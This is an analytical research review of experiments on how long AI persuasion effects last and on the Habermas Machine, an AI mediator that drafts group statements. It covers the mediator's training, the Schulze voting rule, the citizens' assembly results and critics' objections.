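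Ordinary noise in the ratings could produce the pattern, though. Suppose two people both answer 70 at first, but one would usually say 60. That person's second rating and their rating a month later will both tend to be lower, even if the conversation had no effect. The carry-over did not differ significantly between people who had the debunking conversation and people who didn't, which fits this explanation and the researchers' own equally well.

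### Why the political effects faded faster

Three follow-ups asked people about the belief or opinion they had originally discussed:

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of AI's immediate effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | Two months | Nearly all, or about 76% if everyone who dropped out reverted |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, political issues | One month | 36% and 42% |
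| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, political issues | Five to ten months | 14% |

Dropout alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the first two rows. Even under the harsh assumption, the conspiracy effect kept about twice as large a share of its initial size as the political effect did, over a period twice as long.

A more promising explanation is that the conspiracy conversations were about questions with factual answers. Someone who thinks the moon photographs are fake because they show no stars can learn that the camera's exposure was too short to capture them, and once they understand this, the missing stars are no longer a reason for doubt. A policy opinion, however, usually depends on weighing several considerations. A person may accept everything the AI says about the cost of a strike and still return to their earlier opinion a month later, when they are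 thinking less about the cost.

How long a change lasts probably also depends on what people hear afterwards. British adults constantly come across arguments from both sides about housing and immigration, while someone who doubts the moon landings may go two months without thinking about them. This explanation is weaker for committed believers, who often follow sources that repeat the theory. Those sources should have pushed belief back up, unless the participants rarely saw them or found the AI's rebuttal convincing enough to resist them.

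Another difference is that conspiracy participants chose their own topic, whereas the political researchers assigned one. Many people have no settled view on an assigned issue and answer with whatever comes to mind. Just after a conversation, that is likely to be the AI's argument, but a month later it will be something else. If this explanation is right, the political conversations never changed a firm opinion, which would help explain why less of their effect lasted.

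These explanations are compatible, and the existing data can't separate them because the experiments also differed in country, AI model and the wording of the scales. A better test would keep the subject the same and draw all participants from the same pool. Researchers could randomly assign people to discuss either whether a vaccine caused deaths or whether it should be compulsory, then survey both groups again on the same dates.

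### The shape of the decline

If about 40% of an effect remained after a month, the amount that will remain after two is still unknown, because many curves fit an immediate measurement and a single follow-up equally well.

The effect may halve at regular intervals. The share left after *t* days is then 0.5 raised to the power *t*/*h*, where *h* is the half-life. If 40% remains after 30 days, the half-life is about 23 days. Each further month leaves 40% of what was there before, so 16% remains after 60 days and about one ten-thousandth after ten months. Alternatively, the effect may drop quickly to 40% and stay there even after ten months, perhaps because four in ten of the people who changed their minds did so permanently.

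The ten-month follow-up result falls between the two patterns. If the effect had halved every 23 days, nothing measurable would have been left of the original 12.9 points, but 1.9 remained. If it had levelled off at 40%, about 5 points would have remained, well above the upper end of the interval. The political results suggest a fast early loss followed by a much slower one. This reading is tentative because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different models and issues. To test it properly, researchers would need to question the same participants at least three times.

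How the change fades matters most if people talk to persuasive AI repeatedly. Suppose a person has one conversation a month, each adds 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated change survives to the next. The change just after each conversation then levels off at about 17 points. If instead 4 of the 10 points are permanent and the other 6 fade within the month, the change reaches 54 points just after the twelfth conversation and keeps growing. Neither forecast is realistic, since the tenth conversation on a subject would surely add less than the first, but they show that a single follow-up reveals little about long-term influence.

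There is hardly any evidence yet on the effect of repeated conversations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most studies used a single simplified encounter, such as rating one message, and called for research that follows people over time. *Talk2AI* (2026) followed people for four weeks as they discussed one topic, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation, with the same model. The researchers recorded more than 30,000 turns of conversation and measured persuasion after each session. They randomly assigned people to one of four models, so the data can show whether models differ over time. To find out what repeated conversations add, researchers would also have to assign some people to one conversation and others to several.

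### Remembering an answer

A person who gives the same rating two months later may still hold the belief, or may remember the earlier answer and want to seem consistent. The second explanation is harder to rule out in the 2024 study because participants had already rated the same sentence three times before the two-month survey, and the 10-day survey may have reminded them of both the sentence and the rebuttal. Sending some participants only the two-month survey would have shown whether the 10-day survey had this effect.

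The political results suggest that memory plays a small part. Those participants also rated the same statements twice and could have repeated their earlier answers just as easily, yet most of the effect disappeared. For memory to explain the difference, people would have to remember a rating about Kennedy's death better than one about rail fares. They might, because the conspiracy participants had written about a theory of their own.

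The surveys about later events avoid this problem because participants have no earlier answers to remember, but their results are very mixed.

Politeness is even less likely to explain an effect that lasts ten months than one that lasts two, so the 1.9 points that remained in the policy study probably reflect sincere change. The other 11 points may have been real changes of mind that faded, or some of them may have been politeness from the start.

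### Persistence is weak evidence of good reasoning

Costello and colleagues take the two-month result as a sign that participants had thought the arguments through. They rely on a psychological theory in which persuasion can take a "central route", where people examine the arguments, or a "peripheral route", where they respond to superficial cues such as a speaker's identity. According to the theory, change by the central route lasts longer.

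By the same theory, AI's political effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders, because AI sent long messages almost instantly, which may have given people less opportunity to think of objections. The ten-month follow-up found no sign of faster fading, but its margins of error are too wide to provide strong evidence either way.

The fact that a change in belief lasts is weak evidence that it was well reasoned. The conspiracy beliefs in the 2024 study had also lasted, often for years, and the researchers would not say that this made them reasonable. False beliefs based on lies can last too, if nobody corrects them. A change that fades wasn't necessarily irrational either, because a person who is persuaded by a good argument in May and hears a better reply in June ought to move back.

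In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), some participants talked with a model programmed to favour deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, and others with a model programmed to favour utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall consequences. Both groups moved towards their model's view, and both shifts were still visible two weeks later. The researchers conclude that people had internalised the arguments. They may have, but the groups moved in opposite directions, so the persistence of the shifts doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. The shift towards deontology had partly faded and the shift towards utilitarianism had not faded significantly, but with about 60 people in each group, that difference may be due to chance.

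The most useful comparison would be of how long true and false persuasion last on the same topics. If people kept what they learned from debunking but gradually lost what they picked up from bunking, debunking would have the larger lasting effect, even though the immediate effects are about equal. The bunking experiments can't test this because the researchers corrected the false claims before participants left, as ethics required.

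## How the AI mediator writes a group statement

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI argued for a position. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024), a language model instead read the opinions of a small, divided group and wrote a group statement, a short text that all the members might endorse. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, named the system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement by reasoning together. The name is open to question because the group's members never talk to each other.

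### From private opinions to a chosen statement

The groups usually had five members, all living in the United Kingdom. They considered three questions in about an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question, the procedure went as follows:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A generative model, the language model that does the writing, reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
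3. A reward model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the 16 candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several such winners.
5. The members read these statements, rate them and rank them. The same voting rule combines their real rankings.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the statement that won.
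7. The generative model drafts revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The system and the members then choose among them as before.
8. The members say whether they prefer the first winning statement or the revised one.

A statement therefore has to win two elections, first on predicted votes and then on members' real votes. The simulated election lets the system consider many drafts without anyone having to read them all. But members can choose only among the drafts that survive it, so if the reward model misjudges what a member wants, the group may never see the draft that would have suited that person. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, compare this problem to a confusing ballot paper. They warn that the predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting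 their views into words.

In an example from an earlier version of the system, which had no critique step, three people answered a question about lowering speed limits. One thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some limits in built-up areas reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits to save fuel, cut pollution and prevent deaths. The third was mostly happy with the current limits. The system drafted a statement that the current limits were appropriate, with proposals for stricter enforcement near places such as schools and for teaching drivers how speed affects fuel use and pollution. The draft included some of the second person's reasons for lower limits but did not propose lowering them.

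### Training the two models

Both models began as versions of Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022. The generative model has 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the reward model has 1.4 billion. Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, the generative model on data from 578 groups, whose 2,473 members had discussed 1,630 questions. (The 2026 paper gives 2,110 participants and doesn't explain the difference.) The model learned to turn each group's opinions and critiques into the kind of statement that participants had rated as high quality.

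The reward model learned from rankings. If a participant ranked A over B over C, the researchers split the ranking into three choices: A over B, A over C, and B over C. The model gives each statement a score *r* that depends on the statement and on the participant's opinion. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

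Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people made become more probable. The same statement can score high for one member and low for another because their opinions differ.

Most of the benefit seems to come from this prediction step and the election that follows it. When the researchers tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election mattered most for how strongly groups endorsed the statements. Their small reward model also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model that they had only given written instructions. Google has since replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro several times, so the comparison shows the value of training on people's real rankings but doesn't show that a small model would still do better than a current large one.

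### How the voting rule picks a winner

The rule is the Schulze method, which Markus Schulze designed for elections in which voters rank the candidates. It compares the candidates two at a time. Suppose three of five members rank statement A over B over C, and the other two rank B over C over A:

| Comparison | Members preferring the first | Members preferring the second |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 2 |
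| A against C | 3 | 2 |
| B against C | 5 | 0 |

A wins both of its comparisons, so it is the group statement, although two of the five members rank it last. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) states that a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head is always the only Schulze winner. A statement that more than half the members rank first will therefore always win.

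Sometimes no candidate beats all the others. Suppose a group of seven prefers A to B by 5 to 2, B to C by 5 to 2, and C to A by 4 to 3. The Schulze method then compares chains of wins, where a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winning side in its narrowest win. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 5, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 4, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, and therefore wins overall, because its direct win over B has a strength of 5 and the only chain from B to A, through C, has a strength of 4.

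Tessler and colleagues chose the method for another property, independence of clones, which means that near-copies of a candidate can't split its vote. Schulze (2018) proves in *The Schulze Method of Voting* that the method has this property. A language model that writes 16 drafts from the same five opinions will probably write several that are nearly the same. Suppose the model wrote three versions of a statement that three members liked, and members simply voted for their favourite. Each of the three might pick a different version, and the statement that the other two preferred would then win. Independence of clones can protect a majority from losing in this way.

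### The 2022 version and its different rule

An earlier system by some of the same researchers would have chosen differently. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also had Chinchilla draft 16 statements and a reward model predict each member's reaction. But they treated the predictions as scores and combined the scores directly. Suppose the predicted agreement in the example, on a scale from 1 to 7, is as follows:

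| Statement | Each of the three | Each of the two | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3.4 | 3 |

These scores match the rankings above, yet B now wins on both the average and the lowest score. The average is the utilitarian rule, which counts everyone's agreement equally. Choosing by the lowest score is the Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, and it looks only at the least satisfied member. Bakker and colleagues used a formula that covers both and everything in between. For members' scores *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the group's welfare is

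*W* = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, the result is the average. As α grows, low scores pull the result down more, until only the lowest one matters. At α = 1, the geometric mean replaces the formula. With α = 2, A falls to 3.3 while B stays at about 5.4.

The 2024 system replaced these rules with rankings. Tessler and colleagues explain in the 2026 paper that adding up scores assumes one person's 6 means the same as another's, and may reward people who exaggerate their likes and dislikes. Rankings avoid that assumption, but they don't record that two members can barely tolerate A while the other three would be quite content with B.

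The choice of rule may matter less in practice than the example suggests. Bakker and colleagues compared their rules in an experiment and found no reliable difference in the average or the lowest agreement. The statements with the highest predicted average agreement already appealed to dissenters more than simpler models' statements did. The 16 drafts may also have been too similar for the rule to make a difference.

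The researchers trained the 2022 system in three steps, which they went through twice. First, people wrote opinions and rated the model's statements for agreement and quality. Next, the researchers fine-tuned the generative model on statements with an average quality rating of at least 6 out of 7. They ignored agreement in this step so that the model would keep producing varied positions to select from later. Finally, they trained the reward model on which statements each person had agreed with more. In all, 1,524 people contributed training data.

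To check whether the statements depended on the group's opinions, the researchers also left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. The excluded members agreed with the resulting statements less than the included members did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated their quality about the same. So the model was relying at least partly on what people had written, not just writing something anybody would accept.

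### Where a minority can gain influence

In the example with A, B and C, the two members can't stop A, however much they dislike it. The voting rule doesn't protect a minority against a united majority, so any protection has to come from what the drafts contain and how the critiques change them.

The rule can still help a minority when the majority disagrees about which draft is best. If one of the three preferred B to A, B would win by 3 to 2. With 16 drafts, several may take the majority's side in different words, so the majority may disagree fairly often. The minority's votes can then decide which version wins.

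Tessler and colleagues call the system fair because every member's vote has equal weight, but they don't claim that the voting rule favours minorities. In the 2026 paper, they add that the drafting step had no special mechanism for producing a representative range of statements and only ruled out exact duplicates. They also point out that a different voting rule could give minorities more influence.

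The researchers' measurements suggest that the critiques matter most. They used a text-analysis model to place every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement, then estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to each statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The researchers' explanation is that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority.

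That is plausible, but a revised statement still has to win both elections. A critique is most likely to succeed if it asks for something the majority can easily accept. In the speed limit example, the other members could easily accept a sentence about pollution, but a lower limit would require them to give up the policy they prefer. The measurement doesn't show which kind of concession a statement made, or whether the text only became vaguer. Vaguer text might also move towards the middle of the line without giving the minority anything it had asked for.

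### Predicted endorsement, persuasion and truth

Tessler and colleagues designed the machine to maximise endorsement, meaning how strongly members agree with the statement. It uses both models to do this. The generative model learns to write statements like those that people rated as high quality, and the reward model learns to predict preferences. The system then keeps the draft that wins the simulated election, which need not be the one with the highest predicted average, as the example of A and B showed.

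This objective differs from persuasion. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the reward model predicted how far a reply would change someone's opinion. The mediator's reward model predicts whether a person with a given opinion will like a statement, so it should favour statements that fit what members already think. Bakker and colleagues say they didn't train their model to adopt a position or persuade anyone.

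Still, training for endorsement can reward some persuasion. People ranked the training statements after reading them, so a statement that changed a reader's mind could rank as high as one that expressed what the reader already thought, and the reward model couldn't distinguish the two. Members' opinions did move closer together in the 2024 experiments, though nobody had told the AI to change them. Bakker and colleagues also concede that they don't know exactly why people preferred their model's statements; better writing may be part of the reason.

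The objective is even further from finding the truth, because no step checks facts. If all five members wrongly believed that crime was rising, a statement that repeated the mistake could please everyone, and correcting it might lose votes. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. The reward model also learns from participants' ratings of quality, which gives good arguments some influence, but participants rated how good an argument looked and probably hadn't checked it.

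In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest that each member could first talk to an AI that explains the topic and counters misinformation, and they cite the debunking experiments as a model. This could improve the opinions that members then give the mediator. But it would also carry the risk found in the bunking experiments, because whoever instructs that AI could shift everyone's opinions in the same direction.

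### How much of this is Habermas?

Tessler and colleagues say they chose the name because Habermas proposed that rational people will reach agreement when they deliberate under idealised conditions. The machine provides some of those conditions. Members write in private, so nobody can interrupt them or make them afraid to state an unpopular view, and all votes count equally. Most members give reasons, which the group statement can include for the others to read.

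But the members can't question or answer those reasons. Someone who wants lower speed limits can't ask the others why pollution isn't a good enough reason. They can only write a critique and see whether the next draft is better. Tessler and colleagues compare the procedure to a caucus, in which a human mediator meets each party privately before proposing terms. The comparison is apt, and a caucus is more a way of negotiating a text than of reasoning together. A member may accept the result because of a good argument, a useful concession or a phrase vague enough to suit everyone, and the voting rule doesn't distinguish between them.

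The political theorist Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that people can't deliberate if they participate privately. He also thinks the designers have misread Habermas. On his reading, people who deliberate must be open to agreement, rather than merely trying to impose their position, but they don't have to agree. Habermas called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's similar argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it.

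The first objection is strong, but Palomo Hernández goes a little too far in attributing members' changes of opinion to the machine imposing an agreement on them. Members may have read a reason in the group statement that they hadn't considered. They would still be responding to a reason, even though they couldn't reply to the person who offered it.

The second objection is only partly right. An election among drafts always produces a statement, from which Palomo Hernández concludes that the process can't end without an agreement. But the members can give every statement a low rating, which would show that they had found no common ground. Tessler and colleagues also say that a statement can describe a range of opinions, and that members may endorse it as a fair account of where they disagree. However, a draft that accurately describes a disagreement competes with drafts that play it down,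 and the system will choose one of those if it expects more members to prefer it.

Palomo Hernández also objects that members had no say in what they discussed. Chinchilla generated the questions from the researchers' examples, and the researchers removed any questions they thought likely to provoke offensive comments. Habermas held that any topic should be open to debate, including the rules of the debate. This is a fair criticism of the experiments but, as Palomo Hernández accepts, not of the mediator, because a group could use the same system on its own questions. Letting members answer each other would be a bigger change, because they would have to see who had objected to what and why, and would lose some of the privacy that protects them from social pressure.

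## What happened in groups that used AI mediation

Tessler and colleagues tested their mediator on British adults between January and August 2023. They report 5,734 participants in total, which seems to include the people whose ratings trained the system, since the experiments below involved about 2,950. Most participants came from an online research platform.

Group members can agree on a statement without agreeing on much else. For example, someone who wants lower speed limits may endorse a statement calling for safer roads without changing their view on the limits. Another member may change their mind about the limits after reading it, and a third may keep their opinion but understand for the first time why anyone disagrees. The researchers measured how strongly members endorsed each statement and their positions on the issue before and after, but did not test how well members understood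 each other.

### Endorsing a statement

To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators, who were not professionals, received training in writing group statements and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the AI's. These bonuses could raise their pay by up to about half. The other members then compared one human statement with one AI statement, without a round of critiques.

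Members preferred the AI's statement to the amateur human mediator's 56% of the time. A statistical model of their choices estimates the probability at 57.5% (95% confidence interval 53.5 to 61.4), a modest advantage. Members also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly and rated their quality higher. The AI wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. Tessler and colleagues consider this speed more important than any superiority over humans.

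The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected all the ratings. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found stronger endorsement of the AI's statements, but they don't claim the same for the rankings or the quality ratings.

A set of 155 people who had not been in the groups judged the statements on nine qualities. They rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising.

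This doesn't match the summary at the front of the paper, where the researchers say that outside judges rated the AI higher for "perceived fairness". In the abstract, they also call the AI's statements more "unbiased". The closest support for either claim is the rating of whether the writer's own opinion showed through, which is weak evidence because one or two of nine ratings may well differ by chance. Only the result for clarity and informativeness would clearly remain statistically significant after the usual correction for testing several ratings.

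In three larger sets of groups, with 1,692 people in all, members wrote critiques and later chose between the first winning statement and the revised one. They preferred the revision 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. People may favour a text because it comes later and they have worked on it, so the researchers tested this with another 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the mediator produced some of the new statements without access to those critiques. Members ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, even after an adjustment for length, so the critiques improved the text and didn't just make people feel involved.

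### Moving closer together

Before and after the whole session, each member also rated a fixed sentence on each issue, such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers scored each group by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's. A group split three to two scores 20, a group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

In the three larger sets of groups, the score rose by an average of 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. One person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so these gains equal a net of about one such move in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. If most of the newly unanimous groups had started with a four-to-one split, lone dissenters joining the majority would account for about 6 of the 8.6 points.

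Members' own reports also suggest that most people didn't change their views. They reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30% of cases and not changing at all in 60%. Yet in two thirds of cases they chose the final group statement, over their own original text, as the best expression of their current view. These figures imply that in at least 27% of cases, people reported no change but still chose the group's statement. They may have thought it expressed their existing opinion better than their own text did.

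People also learn what the others think by reading a group statement, and that alone might bring them together. To check, the researchers recruited 372 more people in 75 groups, who read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement did not increase in these groups. It fell by an estimated half a point, well within what chance could produce, and this change differed significantly from the rise in the mediated groups.

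This is the best evidence that the mediation itself contributed something, but the researchers recruited the comparison groups separately instead of randomly assigning participants to one procedure or the other. They also left out the critiques, so people in the comparison groups spent less effort on each issue. An exploratory analysis makes the missing critiques a less likely explanation for the difference. Groups with a human mediator had no critiques either, and they also moved closer together in the rounds where the human's statement beat the AI's. If that result is sound, much of the convergence comes from having anyone write a statement for the group. But the analysis covers only those rounds, in which the human had written a popular statement.

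Tessler and colleagues say that agreement did not rise when people "directly exchanged views, unmediated". But people in that comparison could not reply to each other, so the experiment doesn't show how the mediator compares with an ordinary discussion.

The researchers collected the second set of ratings at the end of the session and report no follow-up. More than half of the effect of AI conversations about politics disappeared within a month, and changes of position in these groups could fade as quickly.

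### What minorities gained

The revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, more than their 29% share of the group. The margin of error on the 36% runs from roughly 30% to 42%, so the revisions probably favoured the minority, but by an uncertain amount. The measure is also rough, because a text's score on the scale from disagreement to agreement accounted for only 41% of the variation in how its author had rated the issue.

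Although the minority gained influence over the text, people tended to move towards the majority. In the 803 discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of cases and the minority in 20% to 26%. Careless answers would have shrunk the majority, because it has more members who could switch sides by accident.

Dissenters may have joined the majority because the revised statement answered their objections. Or they may have felt they should concede something in return after the majority let them have a sentence or two. The researchers also considered whether members moved towards the majority only because they had read several statements that leaned that way, but groups that saw more such statements did not move significantly further. The researchers conclude that the content of the statements must have mattered, though a weak measure can also miss a real link.

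### The virtual citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected members of the public to discuss policy. Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, which runs such assemblies, to recruit a group of 200 people that matched the British population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony and no period for gathering facts.

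Members endorsed the statements about as strongly as the online participants had, and agreement within groups rose again. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could also see whether opinion moved in the same direction across the assembly. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
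| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the shift in ratings could easily be due to chance. Tessler said at a public talk that opinion had shifted slightly in general and that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected, as reported in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025).

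A biased AI could also push many groups in the same direction. Four of the five shifts were towards positions usually associated with the left; the exception was the shift on national pride. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards agreement when their statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. The estimate was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so the data are compatible with no link or with a fairly substantial one. The assembly also had no comparison group, so it is unclear how far people would have moved after just thinking about the questions for an hour.

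### Reasons, social pressure or vaguer wording

Vague wording can explain why people endorse a statement, but it can't easily explain why they changed position, because they rated the same fixed sentence both times. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for teaching people to find consensus. Its scoring guide warns that a vague statement such as "the wage should be fair" may win wide support and still be of low quality. The outside judges' ratings suggest that the AI's statements were no vaguer than those of human mediators, but they don't show whether the revised statements were vaguer than the first ones. In their 2026 paper on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues concede that the same method might produce short, bland statements in much larger groups.

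Results from the groups whose members read one another's opinions suggest that seeing where others stood was not enough to change people's positions either. But a statement that represents the whole group, and that the group has just voted for, may put more pressure on a lone dissenter than separate opinions do. According to the 2026 paper, participants almost never said they had felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is evidence against strong pressure, but people often fail to notice milder pressure.

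The remaining explanation is that members found good reasons in the statement. In the 2024 experiments, the more strongly people endorsed the final statement, the more their later positions reflected the other members' original views. The researchers take this as a sign that a good statement allowed people to shift. The same pattern would appear if people who were already moving toward the group's view then liked its statement more.

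Most people in the comparison groups gave reasons with their opinions, and those groups still didn't converge, so reading other people's reasons probably isn't enough on its own. The mediator may have presented the reasons better, perhaps by showing how one side's concern fitted with the other's. A combination of reasons and mild social pressure seems most likely, but we can't tell from the data how much each contributed.

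Researchers have hardly tried the four tests from the start of this report on mediation. For the content test, they would remove the reasons from a statement but keep its position. For the source test, they would tell some groups that an AI wrote a statement and tell others that a human wrote the same one. The truth test doesn't apply to most of these questions, because nobody can score an answer on the voting age as correct. The effect of disclosure is also untested, because participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements and were not compared with people who didn't know.

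The most useful experiment not yet run would randomly assign groups to the full statement, the same statement without its reasons, a list of the members' opinions, or a free discussion of the same length. If the statement without reasons worked as well as the full one, reasons would explain little of the convergence. The researchers could then measure understanding directly by asking members to write the other side's case and having their opponents judge it.

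### Better conversations without changed opinions

A year before the assembly's results appeared, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment that aimed to improve understanding rather than produce agreement. In October 2022, the researchers paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In some pairs, one person received help from GPT-3, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. Before that person sent a message, the model suggested three ways to reword it. One restated the partner's point to show understanding, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and the third was more polite. People could send a suggestion, edit it or keep their original message, and they accepted about two thirds of the suggestions.

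The partners of people who had this help rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher, mainly on whether they felt understood and respected. They also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", the willingness to respect opponents' views and let them argue their case. The increase was about 6 points in conversations long enough for all four rounds of suggestions, but only 44% of participants had a conversation that long. The people who used the assistant did not rate the conversation higher, though their reciprocity rose by about as much as their partners' did.

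Opinions on gun policy changed no more than in chats without the assistant. Argyle and colleagues had predicted this and found it reassuring, because it meant the AI could improve a conversation without steering anyone's views. The AI had offered no arguments about guns, and in an analysis of the messages, its rewording changed their tone but not their subjects. The researchers contacted people again nearly three months later and found no lasting effect.

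The experiment shows that people can feel understood without changing their minds. It doesn't show that they understood each other better, because a person can send an accurate restatement of an opponent's argument just by clicking on it, and the opponent may then feel more understood than they are.

In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) used a language model to vary the features of political messages and had people in the United States and Britain reply to them. Messages that gave reasons, kept a respectful tone and showed willingness to compromise made a high-quality reply 1.6 to 2 times as likely. They also made people more open to other views, but did not change their political attitudes.

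These two studies concern pairs or single exchanges, while the mediator experiments concern small groups, so the sizes of their effects aren't comparable. Argyle and colleagues changed how people treated their opponents but did not change policy views. Tessler and colleagues changed some policy views, but did not measure how group members felt about one another.

### Criticism of the mediator

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, objects mainly to this gap. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, he accepts the statistics but, like Palomo Hernández, doesn't think the participants were deliberating. He argues that deliberation involves trust, empathy and friction between people, and that friction helps them discover what the others value. Since the researchers didn't measure respect or trust, they can't tell whether the mediator resolved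 tensions or created only the "illusion of consensus".

Tessler and colleagues concede much of this. At the GovLab's event, Tessler called the method "minimally deliberative", and in the 2026 paper they agree that people who never meet may miss out on trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that a policy can fail if its supporters don't trust each other. But they point out that privacy lets people say what they really think. They also argue that whether a group needs those bonds depends on its purpose, since people ending a conflict need them more than people drafting a document. In surveys after the discussions, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and usually felt they had influenced the outcome.

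Sætra is right about what the experiments measured. People who say they learned about other viewpoints may have done so, but the surveys didn't test whether they had. His stronger claim, that friction would have done more good, also needs evidence. Free discussion can build respect, but it can also let a few confident people dominate.

He also worries that people may trust an AI's statement because they assume it is neutral. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related concern in a May 2025 letter to *Science*. They suspect that participants trusted the mediator partly because they misunderstood how much depended on its designers' choices, according to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*. Pearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?* quotes their point that different voting rules can produce very different decisions from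 the same opinions, and that changing the model's settings would also change which statements it selected.

The researchers' 2026 proposals would partly address this by letting members see the rankings that the system predicts for them and correct mistakes before the simulated election. That would make the process easier to check, but members would still need to understand why the voting rule matters. People probably assume an AI is neutral in some settings but not others. In the COVID-19 experiment described earlier, participants rated a supposed human as more neutral than a supposed AI.

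Other critics doubt that such tools address the main threats to democracy. Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik discussed the mediator alongside two other studies in their commentary *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024). According to Ball's *Critical mass*, they argue that researchers who want to prevent democratic decline should pay as much attention to institutions, electoral rules and political leaders as to individual citizens. Their argument doesn't challenge the results, but it is a reason to expect less from them, since a group of five that agrees on the minimum wage has no power to change it.

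In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues present the AI's statements as proposals for people to discuss, not as binding decisions. They also ask whether people would still take part in good faith if real political interests were at stake. A member who understood the system could exaggerate their opinion to bring the statement closer to their own view. Participants in the 2023 experiments had little reason to do this, because nothing depended on the result.

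### Later trials

As of early October 2026, no independent team seems to have repeated the mediator experiments, but several have tested other ways of using AI in groups.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part in repeated rounds of online dialogue. It ran from April to July 2024, during the war that followed the attacks of 7 October 2023. The team used language models and a ranking method that favours statements with support on both sides. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with the resulting joint statements, which included demands to world leaders.

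Requiring support from each side protects a smaller group better than the mediator's voting rule does, because a majority can't win alone. However, the participants already worked for peace and the case study had no comparison group, so they might have agreed on similar demands without AI. The 84% measures endorsement of the statements and doesn't show that anyone changed position.

AI has done less to increase agreement in experiments where it joins a live discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to divide money among charities, and the researchers varied the model in one experiment and its strategy in another. The AI did not significantly increase consensus in either experiment, though participants preferred having it there. With the AI present, people talked slightly less, and quieter members did not get a more equal share of the discussion.

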